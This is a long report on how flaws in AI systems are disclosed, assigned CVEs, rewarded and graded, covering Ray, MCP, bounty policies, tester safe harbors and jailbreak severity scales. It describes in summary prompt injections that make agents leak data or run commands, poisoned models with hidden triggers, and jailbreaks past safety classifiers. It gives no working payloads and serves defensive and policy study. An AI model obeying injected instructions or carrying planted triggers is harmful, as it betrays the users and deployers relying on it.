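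The CVE number for this flaw was assigned to SGLang because the unsafe loading is in SGLang's code. Its maintainers can remove it, and users can install the corrected version. A repository built to exploit the flaw is closer to malware, since the site that hosts it can take it down but there is no product to repair. A person who finds one should report the file to the host and the loader to its maintainers.

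Safer file formats such as safetensors don't protect against a model that someone has trained to misbehave, because its weights are ordinary numbers and the file loads normally.

### When the maker says the design is intended

InfraScope's false alarms often came from features that run code on purpose. It flagged a notebook in NVIDIA's robot simulator IsaacSim because the notebook executes whatever the user types. The human reviewers rejected the finding because the user was already allowed to run code. Such findings lead to disputes when the reporter and the maker disagree about who would be using the feature.

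Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing work over a cluster of machines. In 2023 the security company Bishop Fox told Anyscale, which develops Ray, that anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could submit jobs to it without logging in, TechTarget reported. A job can be any program, so an attacker could take over the machines. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a CVSS score of 9.8.

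Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) said the company had fixed four of the five reported problems. The company did not fix the fifth, Ray's lack of a login, which it called "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so Anyscale placed the security boundary around the cluster and told customers to keep untrusted machines out. It feared that a login would give a false sense of protection to people who had not secured their networks. It acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication in a later release as an extra layer of security.

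Many customers left their Ray clusters exposed to the internet. Attacks on exposed clusters came to light in March 2024, and in November 2025 *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a new campaign that used the same flaw to turn clusters into a network of hijacked machines that spread the attack. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the earlier attacks, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. Nobody has shown how many of these servers the attackers entered. Anyscale responded to the exposure with a tool that tells users whether their cluster's ports are open, according to Plushcap's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*.

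Ray 2.52.0 added a login based on secret tokens but left it off by default. On November 26, 2025, the security firm VulnCheck, which can assign CVE numbers, issued a second one for that default. Six days later it withdrew the number at the request of MITRE, which runs the CVE program. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the number was withdrawn because the assignment "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the 2023 record. As of October 2026, the 2023 record still stood, marked as disputed and with a note of Anyscale's objection, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023).

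The CVE program had thus relied on the maker's own description of its product to decide whether the second CVE number was valid. This is somewhat reasonable, because without the maker's account of who should have access, a reporter could call any powerful feature a vulnerability. But Anyscale based its security model on the assumption that customers would isolate their clusters, and by 2025 many hadn't. Those deployers needed a warning whether or not the problem counted as a vulnerability, and the disputed record at least gave them one.

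A similar argument began in 2026 over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created as a common way to connect AI assistants to tools and data. In MCP's stdio mode, the assistant's software starts a tool as a program on the same computer, using a command stored in a configuration entry. OX Security found that Anthropic's official software libraries for the protocol would run whatever command the entry contained, even if it did not start an MCP tool. The libraries ran the command before checking that a real tool was answering.

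OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes more than 30 private reports to affected projects and lists ten vulnerable products. Three had patches, one had a warning, and OX had reported the other six but they had no fix. The design choice matters if an outsider can change a configuration entry. OX found web applications that let visitors do so, and an AI code editor, Windsurf, in which a prompt injection could do it without any click by the user. The figures in the title are less informative, since downloading a library makes a system vulnerable only if the application built on it lets outsiders reach the configuration.

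OX had asked Anthropic to change the libraries, for example by running only commands declared in advance in a manifest or only those on an approved list. One such change would have protected every product built on the libraries. Anthropic declined, replying that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default", according to OX's account as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. OX adds that Anthropic considered developers responsible for cleaning the input. Other companies that OX contacted, including LangChain and Cursor, responded similarly. After the report, Anthropic changed its security documentation to advise caution with stdio tools.

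Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* explains the project's reasoning. Starting a tool in stdio mode means running it, so a malicious tool "already has arbitrary code execution", and the libraries do not try to protect the tool and the program that starts it from each other. This is a fair answer to the complaint that an installed tool can harm its user. But the attacker OX describes is a third party who never gains the user's trust and only chooses what the user's computer will start.

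Whether the fault lies in the protocol or in each application depends on whether developers can use the protocol safely. The CVE program's 2020 rules, which Spring and colleagues applied to gradient descent, use the same test, giving each product that uses a method carelessly its own CVE number if a safe way to use the method exists. OX's results are mixed. Several products fixed the problem themselves. But Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, already followed Anthropic's recommendation to allow only certain commands and strip special characters, and OX got past the filter in one step by adding an option to a permitted command. That undermines both Anthropic's answer and one of OX's own proposed remedies, an approved list of commands. The manifest looks sounder because it would set the whole command in advance.

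In practice, CVE numbers went to the individual products, so a developer who starts a new one will find no CVE record for the libraries themselves. The Model Context Protocol project handles repeated flaws better among its official libraries. When someone reports a flaw in one, its maintainers check whether the others share it and try to release the fixes and advisories together. This arrangement covers only official libraries, not the example tools that the project publishes for developers to learn from. The project declares the repository of examples "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting". Developers can therefore copy a mistake from an example into their own tools, and there is no private channel for reporting it at the source.

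### Who answers for weights and datasets?

Each of these disputes involved a maker who could be asked, but for trained weights it may be unclear who the maker is. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open catalogue run by the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, accepts entries about models and datasets as well as software, and covers bias and poor performance along with security. One of its 2025 reports concerns a model on Hugging Face that labels sentences as positive or negative. The model classified the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country.

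*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) entry about bias in a model. Someone pointed out the bias in a public tweet in March 2022, and a warning was later added to the model card. The AVID entry came about three years after the tweet. There was no private report, embargo or CVE number, and the warning is the only remedy the entry records.

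Even a careful reporter would have struggled to identify the source of the bias. The model is DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate Google's BERT, with further training on sentences from film reviews. The bias could have come from BERT's training text, the reviews, or the later training. These have different owners, none of whom could confirm the cause by reading the weights.

Several parties can issue a notice about flaws in model weights, but each has limited reach. The developer can change the model card, but people who have already downloaded the model have no reason to reread it. The hosting site can label or remove its copy. A CVE numbering authority could assign a number if it accepts that the weights contain a vulnerability. NVIDIA opposes CVE records for models but makes an exception for deliberately poisoned ones. AVID accepts reports from anyone, but Krawczyk and colleagues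 found only 40 vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports. It has since grown partly by republishing CVE records. One of these, for Ray, includes the maker's objection (AVID, 2026). It is useful as an index entry but adds nothing about flaws in weights.

Derived models make the problem harder. Suppose the bank's assistant runs on a free model that a contractor fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples, and the free model turns out to be poisoned. The free model's developer can withdraw it and publish a clean one. If the flaw were in a software library, the contractor would install the new version and rebuild. With a model, the contractor has to repeat the fine-tuning on the clean version and retest the result, and the bank has to replace its copy. Until then, the bank is running a file with a different name and different numbers from the one in the notice.

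The planted behavior may have survived the fine-tuning. The contractor can test for it if the notice gives the phrase that triggers it, but publishing the phrase also tells attackers how to exploit every copy still running. Uploaders on Hugging Face can state which model theirs descends from, but they may not fill in the field correctly. A digital signature on the file would show who published it and that nobody had altered it since, but a poisoned model can have a valid signature.

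Someone who finds poisoned text in a dataset has a similar choice of people to tell. The owner of the web page can restore it, but datasets made earlier will still contain the planted text. The dataset's compiler can remove the text and publish a new release, but this doesn't fix models already trained on the old one. The developers who trained those models can act on them, but many do not publish what data they used, so the finder may not know whom to contact. The compiler may not know who downloaded the dataset either.

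## Which reports do AI companies accept, and how are reporters protected?

The owner of a faulty part may not accept a report about it. Companies state which reports they accept in their disclosure policies and bounty rules, where testers can also learn how safe it is to look for flaws. Piao and colleagues compared the rules of 264 companies that sell AI products.

They took the companies from lists kept by Gartner, a market-research firm, in nine categories such as coding assistants, generative-AI apps and data-science platforms. They counted each company once, under its most basic product, so one that trains its own models and also sells a coding assistant became a "model provider". Then they looked for policies as a tester would, in security.txt files (which many websites use to list a security contact), on the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, and through ordinary web searches.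 They found 168 policies, some little more than an email address.

Only 48 companies mentioned AI in their policies. The team split the relevant passages into 422 pieces to label by theme. Two researchers separately labeled the same 100 and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One of them then labeled the rest.

### Who takes reports, and about what

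Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no channel for reports. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a policy but paid nothing, and the remaining 21 gave only a contact address. Model providers did best. Only 8% lacked a channel, and 48% mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the whole sample. Among data-science and machine-learning platforms, 68% had no channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot. That may be true of many, but customers sometimes expose such software to the internet, as they did with Ray.

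The researchers also counted how often policies accepted or excluded each type of fault by name.

| Fault named in the policy | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data the attacker should not see | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
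| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies rarely reject a fault described by its effect on security, but more often reject one described by the attack technique. No policy in the sample excludes unauthorized access to data, but four of the 14 that mention prompt injection exclude it. If a tester finds that text hidden in an email, a form of prompt injection, makes a bank's AI assistant send a customer's records to a stranger, the report's title should therefore mention the stolen records.

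The counts suggest that companies readily accept reports about threats to their own property, though the numbers are small and most companies named none of these faults. Google said it was interested in model extraction because models "often include sensitive intellectual property". It objected that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that a complete remedy may be infeasible. The first objection is reasonable when a user coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but weak when the model gives instructions for a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

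Other companies gave different reasons for excluding AI faults. Eight required more evidence of harm, and seven regarded the behavior as expected, including the travel company Skyscanner, which called some faults "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five said testers could not reproduce the fault reliably, four considered the risk low, and two, including OpenAI, said they had nothing to patch. Having nothing to patch is a good reason not to pay per fix, but not to refuse the reports, since a product's users may need to know about an unfixable fault more than anyone.

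The area these policies cover least accounts for a large share of public complaints about AI. Piao and colleagues matched the companies they studied to 320 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the cases, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. The database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the share of misinformation. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least run a reporting channel for such content and track the trends, though they do not argue that bounties should cover all of it.

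### Three kinds of company

The study sorts companies into three profiles. The 46 companies in the first profile tell testers how to report AI faults. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face, invite such reports and explain what qualifies, often with testing guides or examples. Another 29, among them Apple, Amazon and NVIDIA, add AI products or faults to their ordinary lists of what testers can report, with little explanation. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI reports to a separate channel that paid no rewards, such as a web form.

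The 115 "silent" companies accept security reports but have not written anything about AI. Of the remaining 103, which are "restrictive", seven refuse AI reports outright, as Tripadvisor does, and 96 have no reporting channel. It seems harsh to group a startup that never set up a security mailbox with a company that considered AI reports and declined them. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The 46 companies that explain how to report AI faults and the seven that refuse such reports total 53, five more than the study's count of companies that mention AI.

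Only 33 bounty programs published what they pay for AI faults. Twenty used the same pay scale for these as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most ordinary vulnerabilities of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI fault than for its most serious ordinary vulnerability.

Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to AI rules in archived copies of the policies between 2018 and August 2025, most of them since 2023. The first was an exclusion by Tripadvisor. Academics published a model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample said it wanted such reports until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The study also lists Asana, which makes project-management software, as accepting prompt injection reports in 2020. That date is probably wrong, since the term only came into use in 2022, and the paper gives the month as March in one place and June in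 another.

A study of policies cannot establish how companies handle the reports they receive. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent, even though its policy didn't mention AI. Ten companies ran private programs whose rules only invited researchers could see. Some companies may also say they welcome reports but ignore them. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Boucher and colleagues told makers of commercial language software about an attack using invisible characters. They got little response, and most makers did not fix the problem at the time. Sending real reports to a sample of companies and recording the replies would answer the question better, but it would require genuine vulnerabilities.

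### What the largest companies accept in 2026

OpenAI has changed its position most since the study. Its policy used to state that model problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and it paid nothing for reports sent through its side channel. The safety bounty it opened in March 2026 pays for reports of hijacked agents, to which its 50% threshold applies. It also covers agents that take forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale, model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways around account bans. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the reporter can point to discrete steps that would fix them. Safety and security staff triage reports together and can move them between the safety and security bounties, so choosing the wrong program does a reporter little harm.

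OpenAI's security and safety bounties pay very different amounts. In November 2026 OpenAI kept its top base reward for an exceptional security vulnerability at $100,000 but added bonuses that can bring the total to $172,000, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Earlier in the year, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counted six rewarded reports in the safety program and a recent average payout of $250, the minimum. The most charitable explanation, which the critique considers most likely, is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust. But OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejects good ones.

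Anthropic limits its main bounty to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, under rules dated May 2026. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, but testers can report them by email to a separate address. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists a different address for these reports. Another program pays for jailbreaks that defeat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen what its models receive and produce. Testers must apply to join that program.

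The May rules do not mention prompt injection. A hidden instruction that made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a command without the user's permission would probably qualify, because the company accepts reports about ways around the permission prompt. However, it warns that it is already working on a general fix and may close such reports as duplicates. If a user lets the agent edit files without asking, and the agent changes a file that another program later runs, Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility. Reports that lead only to a new warning in the documentation can earn $100, at the company's discretion. The OLMo report that led to an edited model card would have fit this category well.

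Google moved its AI reports into a separate program in October 2025. They had previously fallen under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Those rules distinguish vulnerabilities, which need a fix, from abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features" and need protection against misuse at scale. The new program pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data through a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for one that leaks sensitive data, SecurityWeek reported. Bonuses can raise a single award to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. One summary of the rules says the program also covers theft of a model's complete parameters and convincing phishing pages produced by Google's AI. Google does not pay for policy-violating text or hallucinations. A prompt injection therefore earns a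 reward if it makes an assistant harm its user, for example by forwarding private mail, but usually not if it only makes the assistant write something it shouldn't.

Rewards for AI reports have been modest so far. Researchers had earned a little over $430,000 for reports on Google's AI products by the time the AI program opened. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* put the total for all the company's reward programs at more than $17 million in 2025 alone.

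Microsoft and Meta had some of the more developed rules when Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies in August 2025. Microsoft had revised its AI rules more often than any other company, mostly to adjust severity ratings and payouts, and had published a separate severity table for faults in AI systems. Meta told testers which circumstances would reduce a payout and excluded faults that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Meta's exclusion and OpenAI's 50% reproducibility threshold don't account for attackers who can keep trying.

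Companies have also begun to restrict reports based on how they are produced. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bug bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Anthropic may close theoretical reports written by AI and requires a working demonstration. Google's main program receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted from December 1, 2026 if they earned $10,000 or more and the vulnerability has been fixed, partly so that researchers and their AI agents can learn from them. Reporters can choose to stay anonymous. The announcement covers the main program and does not mention the AI program, where a public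 record of accepted reports would be especially useful because the boundaries are newer.

### What a tester risks

Testing a model's safeguards usually requires asking for things that the provider's usage policy forbids, so to the provider, a tester's account looks much like an abuser's. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A ban takes effect immediately, needs no court, and can end a project that depends on access to the model. Terms of service may also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Longpre and Appel point out in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that a broad reading of either could cover ordinary testing. For example, someone who runs an attack 50 times to measure its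 success rate will probably use a script, which could count as automatic data collection.

Criminal prosecution is a more distant risk. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and also lets companies sue. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people do not break it just by misusing information they are entitled to obtain. The Court left open whether a limit written only in a contract can make access unauthorized. This matters for AI testing because testers often have valid accounts and break only the rules about what they may type.

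In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors to decline cases against people who look for security flaws in good faith. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, someone who sends a hiring model a thousand invented résumés to see whether it favors one group can't be sure of the same treatment, because bias may not count as a security flaw.

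Copyright law can restrict research on AI systems because software is copyrighted. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, whatever their purpose. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers good-faith security research. Supporters of AI research asked for another to cover tests for bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI, and the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Office to extend the security exemption to AI safety.

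In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended against the requested exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Register considered the research important but concluded that the obstacles came from companies' control over their platforms, not from section 1201. An exemption would not stop a company from closing a tester's account. The decision did not settle whether getting past a model's safeguards can violate section 1201, but the Register was right that the most immediate threat to testers is a ban.

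### Safe harbors for AI research

A company can remove much of the risk by promising not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. In 2024 Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and others asked AI companies for two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed established disclosure practice. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension, with independent reviewers helping to decide who qualified. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal, Longpre said that companies gave explicit permission only through their own selective access programs. Researchers with ties to the leading laboratories could manage under that arrangement, but others feared losing their accounts or their chances of a job at the companies they tested.

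Anyone caught extracting dangerous material can claim to be a researcher. A company that exempts everyone who makes this claim gives abusers an excuse, while one that judges the claims itself can favor friendly researchers. Independent review was meant to solve this problem. In 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed a simpler approach, asking providers not to take legal action unless there was evidence that the researcher had broken the published testing rules. They also supplied contract language that companies could copy.

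HackerOne published a standard Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. According to HackerOne (2026), a company that adopts it recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized, agrees not to take legal action over it, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if a third party makes a claim. It covers tests of model behavior, unintended outputs and ways around safeguards, which HackerOne's older safe harbor for security research does not explicitly mention. New programs get the older one by default, but each company has to opt in to the AI version. HackerOne's announcement did not name any company that had done so.

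Adopting the text does not change a program's scope, which HackerOne says still depends on the assets the program lists. A company can therefore promise not to sue testers who jailbreak its chatbot and still refuse to pay them. It is less clear whether the promise protects a tester who jailbreaks a listed product when the program's rules exclude jailbreaks. HackerOne advises researchers to ask first when conduct is borderline.

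Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbor clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, against 18% of those that don't. Mentioning AI probably doesn't cause the difference. Companies with longer and more complete policies are more likely both to discuss AI and to have a lawyer write a safe harbor. The percentages also show only whether a clause exists, and a clause can be worded so that it leaves out the people who test models.

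Anthropic's clause, for example, commits the company not to pursue legal action over research and disclosure that follow its policy, and to judge a vulnerability under the policy in force when the researcher disclosed it. But the clause includes no promise to leave accounts open, so it offers only the legal half of what the 2024 proposal requested. Anthropic's 2025 policy also excludes adversarial testing of its models from the vulnerabilities it covers. The company invites people to email it jailbreaks, but someone who does so can't be sure that the clause applies.

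Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne recommends against this because a company's first reaction to an embarrassing report may not be fair, and says the two sides should settle disagreements according to accepted practice. Anthropic also asks researchers to keep a vulnerability confidential until it confirms in writing that they may publish, though it says it supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. Jailbreak bounties often require a non-disclosure agreement.

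Other testers work under individual agreements. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI commissions a network of outside experts, called red-teamers, to attack its models, and that some of them work as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers have explicit permission, but OpenAI chooses both the people and the tasks.

Even a generous safe harbor covers only the systems of the company that grants it. Suppose the bank rents its model from an AI company and adopts HackerOne's text. A tester who hides instructions in an email to the bank's assistant has the bank's permission, but the assistant passes them to the AI company's servers, where the AI company's usage policy applies. The AI company may notice the attack and suspend the bank's account, which would cut off the assistant for every customer. The bank can avoid this by getting the AI company's agreement before inviting testers, and a tester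 can ask whether it has done so.

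## How are jailbreaks reported and graded?

Piao and colleagues found that more companies refused reports of jailbreaks than accepted them, and a safe harbor is of little use to a tester if no one will accept the report.

Ordinary disclosure works poorly for jailbreaks. React's advisory listed what deployers should install, but a jailbreak notice usually gives users nothing to install because the company repairs its own service. Publishing the details can also help other people repeat the jailbreak on a competitor's model. If the jailbreak produces instructions for a weapon, people who already have them will still have them after the fix.

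Jailbreaks are also harder to confirm than ordinary software flaws. Outsiders can usually check that a program runs an attacker's commands, but whether a safeguard failed depends on what the company meant it to block and how dangerous the answer was, and the company normally decides both. In June 2026 a researcher announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show one, because a jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. That definition is sensible enough, but Anthropic was applying it to its own product. The same month, Anthropic had a much larger dispute with the US government over another jailbreak of the same model.

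### The recall of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had stronger safeguards, especially classifiers that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

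Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of attacks by its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers on these safeguards before release. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected that people would find narrower ones.

Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards within days, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure. On June 11, however, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that the cyber abilities of every leading company's models worried him. Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's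 largest investors and a major cloud provider, said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees.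 Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. One told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if every developer had to recall a product over a narrow jailbreak, none of the leading developers could release new models. It still supported letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent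 process set by law.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) disclosed that, in one case, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company's first statement had left this out. Anthropic had since tried the same task on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

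The best evidence that the jailbreak was minor comes from Anthropic, the company under accusation. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who coauthored the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model had only done the everyday work of defenders, who find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. Dozens of specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Their knowledge of what other models can do is relevant, but Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The government said it had run its own tests, but those were not public either.

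Anthropic's engineers reached Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. A US official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the issue. According to the official, the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did not think Anthropic's changes were good enough, so the company made more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a specific weakness.

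The fix was a new classifier trained to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, notifies the user, and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that trying to fix the problem would make the model worse for defenders.

The government let selected US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1. iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models* reported that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement. These terms did not specify how serious a jailbreak must be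 to justify a recall. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Just after the recall ended, Anthropic published an early draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a scale that companies and governments could use to discuss future cases. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four criteria.

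| Criterion | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
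| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with language models it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled work and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public |

The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

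An assessor can raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic says the level can be raised if the output is dangerous enough by itself, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with others. Without the option to raise the level, a narrow, difficult and secret technique that exposed one catastrophic vulnerability might get a modest total. The ban on lowering it makes it harder for a company to downplay a finding afterwards, although the company still chooses the four scores that set the minimum.

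*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of the published examples of jailbreak ratings. A prompt that anyone can find and that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. Getting a model to produce a harmless SQL injection example of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a jailbreak's score can change over time. Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used software library, that lets attackers run almost any code on an affected system. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model so that it finds the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. That jailbreak would score high because it would greatly increase what an attacker could do. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the capability gain would be zero because every scanner detects the flaw,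 and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0.

Log4Shell, by contrast, has a CVSS score of 10, according to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, and being widely known doesn't lower it. CVSS rates what an attacker could do to a system that has the vulnerability, and a server left unpatched since 2021 is still just as exposed. The CJS scale instead rates what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities.

If Anthropic's tests on other models were right, Amazon's technique would score zero or close to it for capability gain, and the jailbreak that led to the recall would probably rate CJS-0. The scale therefore builds in the argument that Anthropic made in June. The idea predates the dispute, since Google's (2023) rules for reports about its AI products excluded harm that was "already possible with other tools", such as finding a vulnerability that public analysis software can find.

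Grading a jailbreak by comparison with other available tools is reasonable when the question is how much it helps an attacker today. But if three companies sell models of similar ability, and a simple jailbreak gets the same exploit out of each, each company can point to the other two and none of the jailbreaks counts as severe. A score can also fall because a competitor has released a less guarded model, even though no one has fixed anything. Officials who consider the whole class of models dangerous would have grounds to dispute which tools belong in the comparison.

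Under the discoverability criterion, a jailbreak technique scores higher if the researcher posts it online than if they keep it secret. This makes sense as a measure of urgency, but a researcher who receives a low score may conclude that publishing is the way to get attention. CERT/CC's fixed publication dates were meant to relieve this pressure to publish.

### How other scales treat a jailbreak

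Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns against repeating the mistake of ranking repairs by CVSS score alone, which leaves out whether attackers are using a vulnerability and whether the affected machine is exposed. The CJS scale also leaves out where the model is running, although the same jailbreak matters much more in an agent that can change a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The newsletter's author also argues that the companies whose models are being graded should not own the scale, and suggests the security nonprofit OWASP instead because it is already drafting a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The author is a founding member of that project and admits to the bias.

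Microsoft and Google grade faults in AI products mostly by the harm to someone other than the attacker. In 2025, Microsoft's AI severity table rated a prompt injection critical if it let an attacker take another user's data without that user doing anything. Google sets rewards by the type of harm and the importance of the product, and its table does not cover jailbreaks. Such tables work for a hijacked assistant that forwards private mail. In a jailbreak, though, the user is the attacker and the eventual victim may have no connection to the product. The CJS scale fills this gap only for cyberattacks, so it does not grade a jailbreak that yields help with a biological weapon.

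### Secrecy, grading and missing channels

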